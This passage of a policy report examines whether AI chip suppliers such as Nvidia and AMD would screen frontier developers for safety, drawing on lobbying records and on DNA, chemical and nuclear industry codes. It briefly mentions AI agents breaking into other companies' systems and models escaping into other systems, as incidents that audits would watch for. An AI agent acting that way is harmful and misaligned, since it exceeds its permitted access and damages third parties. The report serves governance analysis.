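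| Public spending on AI for cyber defence | An increase |

People would mostly blame the developer for an AI accident, which may reassure some chip suppliers. Being spared the blame would protect suppliers from a boycott, but a freeze on data centres would reduce their sales no matter whom the public blamed. Siemens, for example, left the nuclear business after Fukushima, although it was not held responsible for the accident.

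A government might also protect the chip industry because it considers AI important for national power. President Trump welcomed Huang's reinstatement and wrote that the country needed his leadership to support the wider economy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Is Now Second To Apple In The World’s Most Valued Companies*. Chris Murphy of the trading firm Susquehanna told Globes that he doubted the Democratic victory would endanger AI construction, because the president can veto laws and data centres bring jobs and tax revenue. France's nuclear programme offers some support for this view. France wanted to rely less on imported oil, so it kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and brought most of its fleet into service in the 1980s.

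A president can't veto a decision by the governor of Texas, though, and the next president may take a different view. If suppliers see an even chance that governments would shield them completely, the gain in the example falls from $1.5 billion to $750 million a year, which would still pay for nine refusals during a shortage.

Some disasters might even increase demand for chips. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals, governments and companies would probably spend heavily on AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a disaster lowers the supplier's value by 30% and a 40% chance that it raises it by 10%. The expected loss is then

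0.6 × 30% − 0.4 × 10% = 14%,

and the yearly gain from safety conditions falls to $700 million. A supplier would expect to profit from a disaster only if it put the chance of the rise above 75%. Investors didn't expect that much extra demand in September, when they bought shares in cybersecurity companies and sold shares in chip companies.

Nvidia's experience with export controls may make its executives too confident that the company could survive a backlash. When Nvidia lost sales in China, buyers elsewhere were waiting for chips. After a disaster, several large countries might restrict data centres at the same time, and Nvidia would have few other buyers.

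### Managers and shareholders with short horizons

Safety conditions cost a chip supplier sales every year, and the losses appear in the next quarterly report, but the chief executive may never see the benefit. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, the chance of at least one in five years is 4.9%. Conditions that lower the yearly chance to 0.9% reduce the five-year chance to 4.4%. Either way, an executive who serves five years will probably leave without a disaster, and nobody will be able to tell whether the conditions prevented one.

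AMD's Lisa Su said during the November sell-off that the market can be "a little bit short-sighted" and that she invests for "three to five years and beyond". She was defending spending on computing, which should bring in revenue within that period, whereas safety conditions might take decades to pay off. Nvidia's Jensen Huang may have a longer horizon than most executives, because he co-founded the company in 1993 and still owns about 3% of it. If a disaster cut Nvidia's current value by 30%, he would lose more than $30 billion.

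Shareholders can react to distant risks when they notice them. On 5 November they sold chip shares partly because companies might not be able to build some data centres in 2028. They could judge that risk from election results and analysts' estimates of the capacity at risk. But they have no comparable way to see that a supplier's audit has lowered the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so they are unlikely to reward the supplier for it.

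Index funds have a wider interest in preventing a disaster, because they own shares in thousands of companies. An accident that disrupted banks and hospitals would hurt many of their other holdings as well as Nvidia. They could use their votes to ask Nvidia to impose safety conditions that its own profits wouldn't justify. But they compete on low fees and spend little on overseeing any one company.

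## What suppliers' lobbying reveals about their preferences

Shareholders are unlikely to press a supplier to set safety conditions, but a law could impose the same conditions on every supplier. In the two-supplier game, such a law would raise each supplier's yearly profit from 100 to 103 if joint screening is profitable. A supplier that avoids setting conditions only because it fears its rival should therefore support the law. If it lobbies against the law, it must have another objection. It may expect joint screening to lower its profit to 98, or it may think the law is badly written.

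Congress hasn't voted on a bill that would make chip suppliers judge how safely their buyers develop AI. The nearest test of suppliers' preferences is a group of export measures from 2025 and 2026, most of which would apply to Nvidia and AMD alike.

| Measure | Main requirement | Against | For | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Limits on AI chip exports to most countries | Nvidia, the chip industry's association, Oracle | Anthropic, which wanted parts of it stricter | Never enforced; rescinded in November |
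| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get chips before Chinese ones | Nvidia, the association | Microsoft, Anthropic, reportedly Amazon | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters track where advanced chips are | The association | Six companies that track shipments | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Nvidia, reportedly, on access to chips abroad | Senators from both parties | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
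| Match Act | Allied countries stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | No known position from Nvidia or AMD | Senators from both parties | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

The table puts AMD on neither side of any measure because its lobbying reports don't reveal its position. In its report for early 2026, AMD (2026) lists the GAIN AI, Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts without stating a position. A company can list a bill that it supports, opposes or wants to amend (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). AMD belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed at least two of the three bills, but members don't always agree with their association.

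### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office in January 2025. The rule let the United States and 18 close allies buy AI chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. Most other countries had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s per country at about 15,832 units per chip, although cloud companies that met security requirements could install more.

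Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and argued that it would weaken America's lead in AI. The association complained that the government had rushed it out without properly consulting the industry. Nvidia also spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, up from $80,000 to each of two lobbying firms a year earlier.

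Unlike Nvidia, Anthropic asked BIS to keep the rule and to lower the number of chips that a buyer in the middle group of countries could get without a licence. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips, so the rule would have cost it much less than it would have cost Nvidia. Microsoft asked the Trump administration to remove the caps but keep the security requirements.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The suppliers' opposition to the rule is consistent with a dislike of even uniform limits, but its caps on chip exports would have reduced every American supplier's total sales. Microsoft's response suggests that a company can object to such a cap and still accept conditions on how buyers protect their chips. Nvidia could have made the same distinction, but it attacked the whole rule.

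### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 is the closest of these measures in form to a safety condition, because it would have required suppliers to serve certain customers first. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes a requirement that Nvidia and AMD offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Supporters included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Chris MacKenzie of that group noted that Nvidia was then developing a new Blackwell chip for China, the B30A.

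Two of Nvidia's largest customers also supported the bill, according to a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report. Microsoft did so publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff of their support. Anthropic backed it too. The bill would have put these companies ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips, so their support is better evidence of a chip shortage than of concern about national security. It also shows that large buyers can side with the government against their supplier when a rule helps them, though they would be unlikely to do so for a safety rule that made them wait.

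In a letter to congressional leaders, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called the bill impossible to comply with and said it would irreparably harm global demand for American chips. Several of the association's objections are to how the bill is drafted, and some of these apply more than others to a safety rule.

| The association's objection | Would it apply to a safety rule for American developers? |
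|---|---|
| No seller can certify that nobody in the United States wants the chips | No, because the seller would certify something about the buyer |
| Any American could block an export indefinitely by showing interest in the chips | Only if rivals could challenge a buyer's safety record |
| Applicants would have to publish prices, customers and other confidential information | Partly, since safety tests also produce sensitive information |
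| The law would freeze technical thresholds that are already out of date | Yes, because tests for dangerous abilities also become outdated |
| Foreign customers would see American supply as unreliable | Much less, if the rule covered only American buyers |

The association also objected that the bill would cover gaming chips and extend controls to more than 140 additional countries. Supporters describe a far narrower bill, mentioning only China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other "countries of concern".

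Lost revenue alone doesn't explain why Nvidia fought the bill so hard. During the shortage of late 2025, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to American buyers, so the bill mainly threatened later orders from China. Nvidia may have feared that Chinese buyers would switch permanently to Huawei, or that more chips would soon be available and it would need the Chinese market. It may also have objected to the government having any say in how it allocates chips. If that was its reason, it would probably also oppose a law that gave careful developers priority.

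Eastland writes that Nvidia led the effort to remove the bill, with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December 2025. At the Senate hearing a year later, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the bill, reminded Huang that he had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang replied that he did not recall saying so and did not know the bill's details. He may sincerely accept the bill's aim and dislike only its means, but if so, he fought it without learning which parts he would have had to change.

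### The three bills of 2026

Banks's next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has done better than his previous one. It would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips and, according to Eastland, block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The White House added provisions on this subject in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

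The same article cites a report in *The Information* that Nvidia had been one of the strongest opponents in Washington of limits on such remote use. The limits would bind AMD as well, and many of the affected chips would sit in data centres outside China owned by neoclouds. Nvidia was apparently trying to keep customers that both companies wanted, and didn't regard a common rule as protection from AMD. The November BIS rule on remote access has since imposed some of these limits.

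The Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). A version its sponsor offered as an amendment in June would give the Commerce Department a year to write the final rule and allow it to require companies to report to BIS when their tracking fails (House Rules Committee, 2026).

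Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to Congress in support of the Act. They argued that reliable tracking would lead to faster export approvals and larger sales, because officials could approve deals in countries such as Malaysia with less fear of diversion. Some of these companies could expect to earn money from the Act, but their argument is sound enough that a supplier might have made it. If tracking persuaded the government to allow more exports, Nvidia could gain from a rule that its trade group opposed.

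The Match Act reveals little about chip suppliers' preferences, because its main burden falls on equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It could help Nvidia by slowing the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. Eastland reports that lawmakers softened it to let the equipment makers keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three bills in the final defence bill. As of 4 December Congress had not voted on that bill, though it has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century. The three bills had just survived the reconciliation of the House and Senate versions, during which, Eastland notes, the administration typically lobbies for final changes. Nvidia's reported resistance and the association's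 statement had so far failed to keep the bills out, perhaps because Nvidia had lost support in both parties over the Megaspeed affair.

### Whether suppliers can track their chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association refused to support what it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also warned that complex and costly security features could undermine trust in American chips.

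Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, gives a different account. According to Infobae, he told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they said that of course they could do it. Foster added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. He is also trying to pass the bill, so his memory of a private conversation does not alone establish what Nvidia believed.

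Other evidence makes his account plausible. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software that verifies a chip's location "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes work on the H100. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was also the cheapest method. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do much of this.

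The association and Nvidia's engineers could both have been right. The association represents many companies, and software that works on Blackwell might not work on another member's chips, or even on Nvidia's older ones. A method can also work in a laboratory and fail across millions of chips. But the Act never required a particular mechanism. Infobae reports that companies could instead inspect sites or submit sworn statements, which would be easier to cheat but certainly feasible. The association's objection to on-chip mechanisms therefore applied to only one way of obeying the law.

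If Nvidia knew that it could comply more cheaply than its rivals, it had a commercial reason to support the Act, because they would have to spend more to meet the same rule. Nvidia didn't publicly support the Act, so it either saw no such advantage or thought that government control and foreign distrust would cost it more.

The dispute matters because a supplier could also claim that safety conditions are infeasible. Even if auditors had several workable ways to test a developer's model, a supplier could call a testing requirement infeasible by describing the hardest one. Regulators would need an independent technical opinion before accepting such a claim.

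### Spending on lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying every quarter. The table gives amounts from those filings.

| Company or group | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | January to September 2025 | $3.46 million |
| Nvidia | October to December 2025 | $1.44 million |
| AMD | October to December 2025 | $1.67 million |
| Nvidia | January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |
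| Semiconductor Industry Association | January to March 2026 | $0.45 million |
| Nvidia | July to September 2026 | $2.15 million |

The 2025 figures for Nvidia come from a shareholder resolution on the website of the investor group ICCR and from the data company Quiver Quantitative. The next three amounts come from filings by AMD (2026), Nvidia (2026) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026), and the last comes from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog Project On Government Oversight gives a higher total for Nvidia in 2025, about $6 million compared with $640,000 in 2024, probably because it includes payments to outside lobbying firms.

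AMD reported spending more on lobbying than Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, although its revenue was a fraction of Nvidia's. The two companies use different accounting methods, so the comparison is rough. It still counts against the idea that AMD leaves lobbying to Nvidia and benefits for free, which the earlier argument about large and small suppliers might suggest. However, AMD's lobbyists also worked on factory subsidies and investment abroad, and the filing doesn't divide the spending by subject.

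The same problem affects Banks's claim at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia's lobbying filings show about $4.9 million for all of 2025, on subjects that included energy and quantum computing, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that was spent on this bill.

These amounts are also too small to show how much Nvidia cares. At the revenue rate of the October 2026 quarter, the company takes in $2.15 million in less than three minutes. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on lobbying in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. So Nvidia has only recently reached the normal level for a giant technology company. The rise since 2024 shows that export rules, and Washington in general, now matter more to Nvidia,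 but the bills it fought and the reasons it gave are much better evidence of its preferences.

### China, Huawei and bad drafting

All of these measures concern which countries get chips and where the chips are. A supplier might oppose them because it wants to sell to China, but have no objection to checking how an American developer tests its models. Losing the Chinese market would cost it far more than the few shipments that a mild safety condition might delay.

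The measures weren't uniform across the world either, because they did not bind Huawei. In the game, a law removes a supplier's fear of losing sales to rivals only if it binds every rival. If American law stops Nvidia and AMD from selling to a buyer in Malaysia, neither loses the sale to the other, but the buyer may order from Huawei. This fits Nvidia's main complaint about the controls, that they strengthen its foreign competitors.

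If a safety rule applied to developers in the United States, suppliers would have much less reason to complain that Huawei would take the orders they refused. An American developer has few realistic options beyond Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and chips of its own design, and US law could bind all of those suppliers. Huawei's chips are slower, and BIS has warned that using them carries a legal risk. Suppliers could still object that the rule would slow their customers while Chinese developers continued. If they opposed this rule too, that would be stronger evidence of their preferences than all their lobbying on China.

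Suppliers may also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, which further weakens any inference from their lobbying to their preferences. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, argues against making companies track their chips but proposes more money and staff for BIS to enforce the existing rules. Someone can hold that view and still want smuggling to stop. The proposal also suits suppliers, because taxpayers would pay for the enforcement.

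In some statements, Nvidia went further and questioned whether there was a problem to solve. According to Infobae, it told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the known diversion of American chips was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than jetliners and pickup trucks do. Nvidia was arguing that the law had little purpose, whereas a company that objects only to a law's wording usually proposes other wording.

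A small calculation shows how far the evidence should move an observer. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the two cases in the game, where joint screening pays each supplier either 103 or 98. Suppose also that a supplier would oppose a clumsy rule about China 95% of the time in the second case and 70% of the time in the first, because it has so many other reasons to oppose it. After seeing the opposition, the observer should put the chance of the second case at

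0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%.

If a supplier in the first case would oppose a well-written safety rule that bound all its rivals only 10% of the time, the same observation would raise the chance to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%.

The percentages are invented, but on any similar numbers the lobbying record is only mild evidence that suppliers would lose from joint safety conditions.

### State safety laws and Huang's remark

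California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the closest American lawmakers have come to a safety rule on the supply of computing power. The bill would have required companies that ran large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train one of the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down that customer's use. These duties fell on cloud companies, not chip sellers, so the bill would not have limited whom Nvidia could sell to.

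Chip companies played little public part in the debate over the bill. AMD and Intel were among the founding members of the AI Alliance, a group launched by Meta and IBM. The Alliance opposed the bill, but its main concern was models that anyone can download. In 2025 California passed a narrower law on frontier developers, which Anthropic endorsed. The law requires nothing of Nvidia as a chip seller, so Nvidia had little reason to campaign for or against it.

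Huang has been clearer about state laws in general. On 3 December 2025, the day the GAIN AI Act failed, he urged Congress to oppose legislation letting states regulate AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. He said a single federal regulation would be wiser. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the same month. Huang's position then was compatible with wanting a common safety rule, since a federal law would bind every American company equally and spare them 50 different standards.

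In September 2026, however, Nvidia's chief executive said that no new laws were needed. This is the most direct evidence of how he regards safety rules, because the remark was about AI safety and not China. The heads of several frontier developers were supporting a slower pace at the time, so he had an opportunity to say that Nvidia would accept conditions if they applied to its rivals too. If he had wanted to screen buyers and only competition from AMD was stopping him, he would have had good reason to say so.

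Huang's remark was only one sentence about AI in general, not a response to a bill that would make chip suppliers check their customers. He may believe that existing laws on product safety and crime already cover the dangers. He considers current fears about AI exaggerated, so he would expect little benefit from almost any safety rule. In terms of the game, he probably values preventing a disaster at close to zero, in which case even joint screening would lose money.

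Nvidia has accepted shared safety commitments when they carry no penalty. On 29 September it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta in signing the voluntary White House accord, which provides for internal controls, board oversight and outside audits of the AI systems they develop. Its lobbyists also discussed "responsible AI design" with officials that quarter, according to UA.News, but the lobbying filing doesn't include what they asked for. Two weeks after the accord, Huang said he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, a decision Nvidia would make for itself. A law would take away that discretion, which he has so far defended more consistently than any particular view of safety.

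## A common code for all suppliers

Chip suppliers could agree to attach the same safety conditions to their sales without waiting for a law. A developer that failed the conditions would get no new chips from any participating supplier, so a supplier that refused it wouldn't lose the order to a rival. As in the two-supplier game, the agreement helps only if joint screening is profitable. A joint refusal to sell may also breach competition law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that in September 2026 subscribers sued four AI developers merely for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

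### What the code would specify

Most buyers of AI chips pose little danger, so the code needs to cover only those above a minimum size. A threshold of 30,000 H100-equivalents would be reasonable. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The 30,000-chip threshold is about 40 times the one in the November export rule, so the code would leave out most of the buyers that exporters now have to check. All five of the largest developers would be far above it. The count has to include a developer's chips at every site and cloud it uses, because otherwise the developer could avoid the code by splitting them between data centres.

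A covered developer would have to show three things before its next chips shipped:

- An outside evaluator has tested its most capable model for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
- It has reported serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems.
- It protects its models from theft.

The evaluator could also record a cryptographic hash of the model it tested, which is a short string computed from all the numbers that make up the model. The hash changes if any of those numbers changes, so an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the released model. Developers update their models often, so the common code would have to specify how large a change requires a new test.

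Independent evaluators would judge the results and tell suppliers only whether a developer had passed. It matters who pays these evaluators. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, economists led by Esther Duflo instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, which made the auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits. A chip code could use the same arrangement, funded by a small fee on every chip sold.

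A developer that failed an evaluation would get a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to correct the problem. If it didn't, it would go to the back of the queue for chips, and if it still did nothing, all members would stop supplying it. The developer would need somewhere to appeal, because evaluators make mistakes and rivals might try to influence them.

The code also needs a way to catch members that cheat. Inspectors could compare each supplier's shipping records with the computing power that developers declare. Suppose a member gains g by secretly supplying a refused developer, and inspectors discover such a sale with probability p. A penalty F removes the gain if

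p × F > g.

During a shortage, the refused developer in the earlier example might offer 2% above the usual price for its 100,000 chips, earning the supplier an extra $80 million. If inspectors catch half of these sales, the penalty has to exceed $160 million to deter them. In a slump, no other buyer wants the chips, so the supplier gains the full $3 billion of gross profit and the penalty has to exceed $6 billion. Expulsion would be a poor penalty because an expelled supplier could sell to anyone. Members would have to deposit money in advance, or a government would have to fine them.

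### Which suppliers would have to join

The table shows how much computing power came from suppliers that would be outside the code, based on market shares from the third quarter of 2024.

| Members | Share of computing power sold by members | Sold by others in the quarter, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | 530,000 |
| Nvidia, AMD | 73% | 367,000 |
| Nvidia, AMD, Google | 86% | 190,000 |
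| Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | 96% | 54,000 |

If only Nvidia and AMD joined the code, a developer they refused could look for 100,000 H100-equivalents among the 367,000 that other companies supplied that quarter. If Google and Amazon also joined, the developer's order would be larger than everything sold outside the code that quarter, most of which was Huawei's. Suppliers make far more chips now, but Google has also begun selling TPUs directly to customers, so Google's membership matters more than its old share suggests.

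Google and Amazon also make chips for their own use. A code that covered only sales would apply when Google supplied TPUs to Anthropic but not when Google DeepMind used them, and Google's competitors would be unlikely to accept that. The code would have to treat chips a company makes for itself as if it had sold them. It would also have to cover OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, with Broadcom as the supplier. Google has the weakest reason to agree because it depends least on Nvidia.

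Cloud companies would also have to accept the code's terms. They already own most of the world's AI chips, and a ban on buying new chips wouldn't much affect a developer that could rent 100,000 from them.

Huawei and the other Chinese makers would stay out of the code. Huawei supplied only 3% of the computing power sold in that quarter of 2024, so it couldn't have filled a large order from abroad without taking chips from its Chinese customers. American developers would therefore shift little of their buying to China, at least for some years. The code would do nothing about careless developers in China, though, and American developers would complain about that.

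### Gene synthesis companies that screen their customers

The closest precedent comes from companies that make DNA to order from genetic sequences their customers send. Most orders serve ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat.

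Three years later, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). They agreed to compare every order with a database of dangerous pathogens and to check the customer. The five had about 80% of the world's capacity, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025) reports that the IGSC had 40 members from ten countries by 2025. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* estimates that the consortium's coverage was still roughly 80%. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. This estimate assumes that non-members never screen and that their orders are of average size.

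Members pay for the screening themselves. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order. The cost of checking an order stays roughly constant as the price of DNA falls, so screening takes a larger share of each sale. A $5 check, for example, would be 1% of a $500 order but 10% of a $50 order. This would be much less of a problem for chip suppliers, because even a $10 million evaluation would be only 0.25% of a $4 billion order.

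Tests have found serious gaps in suppliers' screening. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were legal to sell, but the suppliers should have noticed what they were. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that several screening programs missed them. Updated programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The consortium may not find such failures because, according to EBRC, suppliers must demonstrate their screening when they join but never have to repeat the test.

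Many of these suppliers now want a law requiring screening. The DNA companies Twist and Ansa joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI in asking Congress for one, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Established suppliers might hope that a law would burden smaller rivals, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. But free screening tools exist, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out, which makes this motive less convincing. The suppliers are acting as if they would benefit from screening as long as their competitors had to do it too. No chip supplier has asked for a comparable law.

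On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. A government laboratory will test the suppliers and their screening software by sending them disguised orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can still skip the screening.

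Leaving 20% of the DNA market outside a code is dangerous, because a terrorist needs only one small order, which a single small supplier can fill. A frontier AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and a small supplier outside the code couldn't make that many. The same coverage would therefore protect much better against a careless AI developer than against a terrorist.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

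In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Other chemical companies feared that the public would blame them too. Webb's *Voluntary Codes* quotes Jean Bélanger, the head of the Canadian industry's association, as warning that "we will all be tarred by the same brush". His association created a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and its American counterpart adopted the code in the late 1980s. Members promised to reduce pollution and accidents and to involve nearby communities. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, some people argue that the companies mainly wanted to head off extensive regulation.

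*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members over about a decade. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry was becoming cleaner in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress while falling behind non-members.

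*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three reasons such codes fail. Companies with the worst records join because they most need a better reputation (adverse selection). Members can neglect their promises because nobody checks (moral hazard). Companies outside benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). The American association could expel members but didn't expel those that broke the code.

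Economists later compared plants owned by members with similar plants owned by non-members, and again found no benefit. On several measures, the members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to the others. In 2002 the industry's American association said it had modernised the code's management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The two studies mostly cover earlier years, so they are good evidence against a code without inspections but weak evidence against the present one.

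### Inspection by other nuclear operators

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch the operators work, interview them and examine maintenance records. The team then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5 and discusses it with the chief executive.

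INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of the other companies learn them, and few want their own plant to have the lowest grade. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under the Price–Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and the amount is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want its competitors' plants inspected properly.

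In 1980 the typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By 2000 it did so less than once a year. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period and companies learned from experience.

INPO's power also depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the chief executive left. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book on INPO that its persuasion worked largely because companies knew the regulator could step in. Inspection by peers can also fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio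 found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

### Why INPO worked better

| Code | Penalty for failing members | Outside inspection | Who pays for one member's accident | State behind the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC | Loss of membership | On joining only | Mostly that member, though new rules might affect all | Guidance; penalties for some buyers from 2027 |
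| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None in practice | None | All share the damage to their reputation | Environmental laws, separate from the code |
| INPO | Bad grades, higher premiums | About every two years | All reactor owners, by law | A regulator that can close plants |

Chemical companies believed that another Bhopal would hurt them all, but their code, Responsible Care, still achieved little, so a shared risk was evidently not enough by itself. The nuclear industry's INPO also had inspections, a penalty for bad results and a regulator. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) saw the weakness in Responsible Care early on and recommended that government and the public share the work of regulation with the industry.

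Three cases can't prove which of these features matters most. INPO also had the advantage that most electricity companies in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. Chip suppliers compete for the same developers, as DNA companies compete for the same laboratories, so a chip code would need stronger penalties than INPO needed.

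The code would also need a standard that experts accept. The gene synthesis consortium found that experts agree on the danger of about 76% of its test sequences and actively dispute only 5%. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement about which models are too dangerous to release. A chip code could begin by covering failures that few people would defend, such as refusing an outside test or hiding a break-in by an AI agent.

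Chip suppliers depend less on one another's conduct than nuclear companies do, because no law makes AMD pay if a developer that uses Nvidia's chips causes a disaster. The suppliers could create that dependence themselves by requiring every member to pay into a common fund after an accident at any covered developer. AMD would then want to know whether Nvidia enforced the code.

### What the White House accord asks of Nvidia

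Nvidia has already signed one common code. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text of the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which asks each signatory for four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
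2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027.

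None of the accord's published text covers sales to others. It makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so Nvidia has promised to audit the models it trains, not the developers that buy its chips. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that AMD's Lisa Su and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting without signing.

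The accord is stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s because it requires an outside auditor. But it has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A developer could choose a lenient auditor, as the factories in Gujarat could.

The accord could still make a supplier code much easier to start. The largest developers signed it too, so they have publicly promised to undergo the audits a supplier would want to see. Nvidia could ask each of them for its auditor's conclusion before the next delivery. A developer could hardly call that unreasonable, and it would have had months of notice.

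### Whether TSMC or a government could enforce a code

A foundry would have trouble singling out one careless developer. Under a common code, it would only have to act against a chip designer that broke the code, which would be easier because the designer is its own customer. TSMC could give the designer less of its scarce packaging capacity until the designer paid its penalty, without stopping all production.

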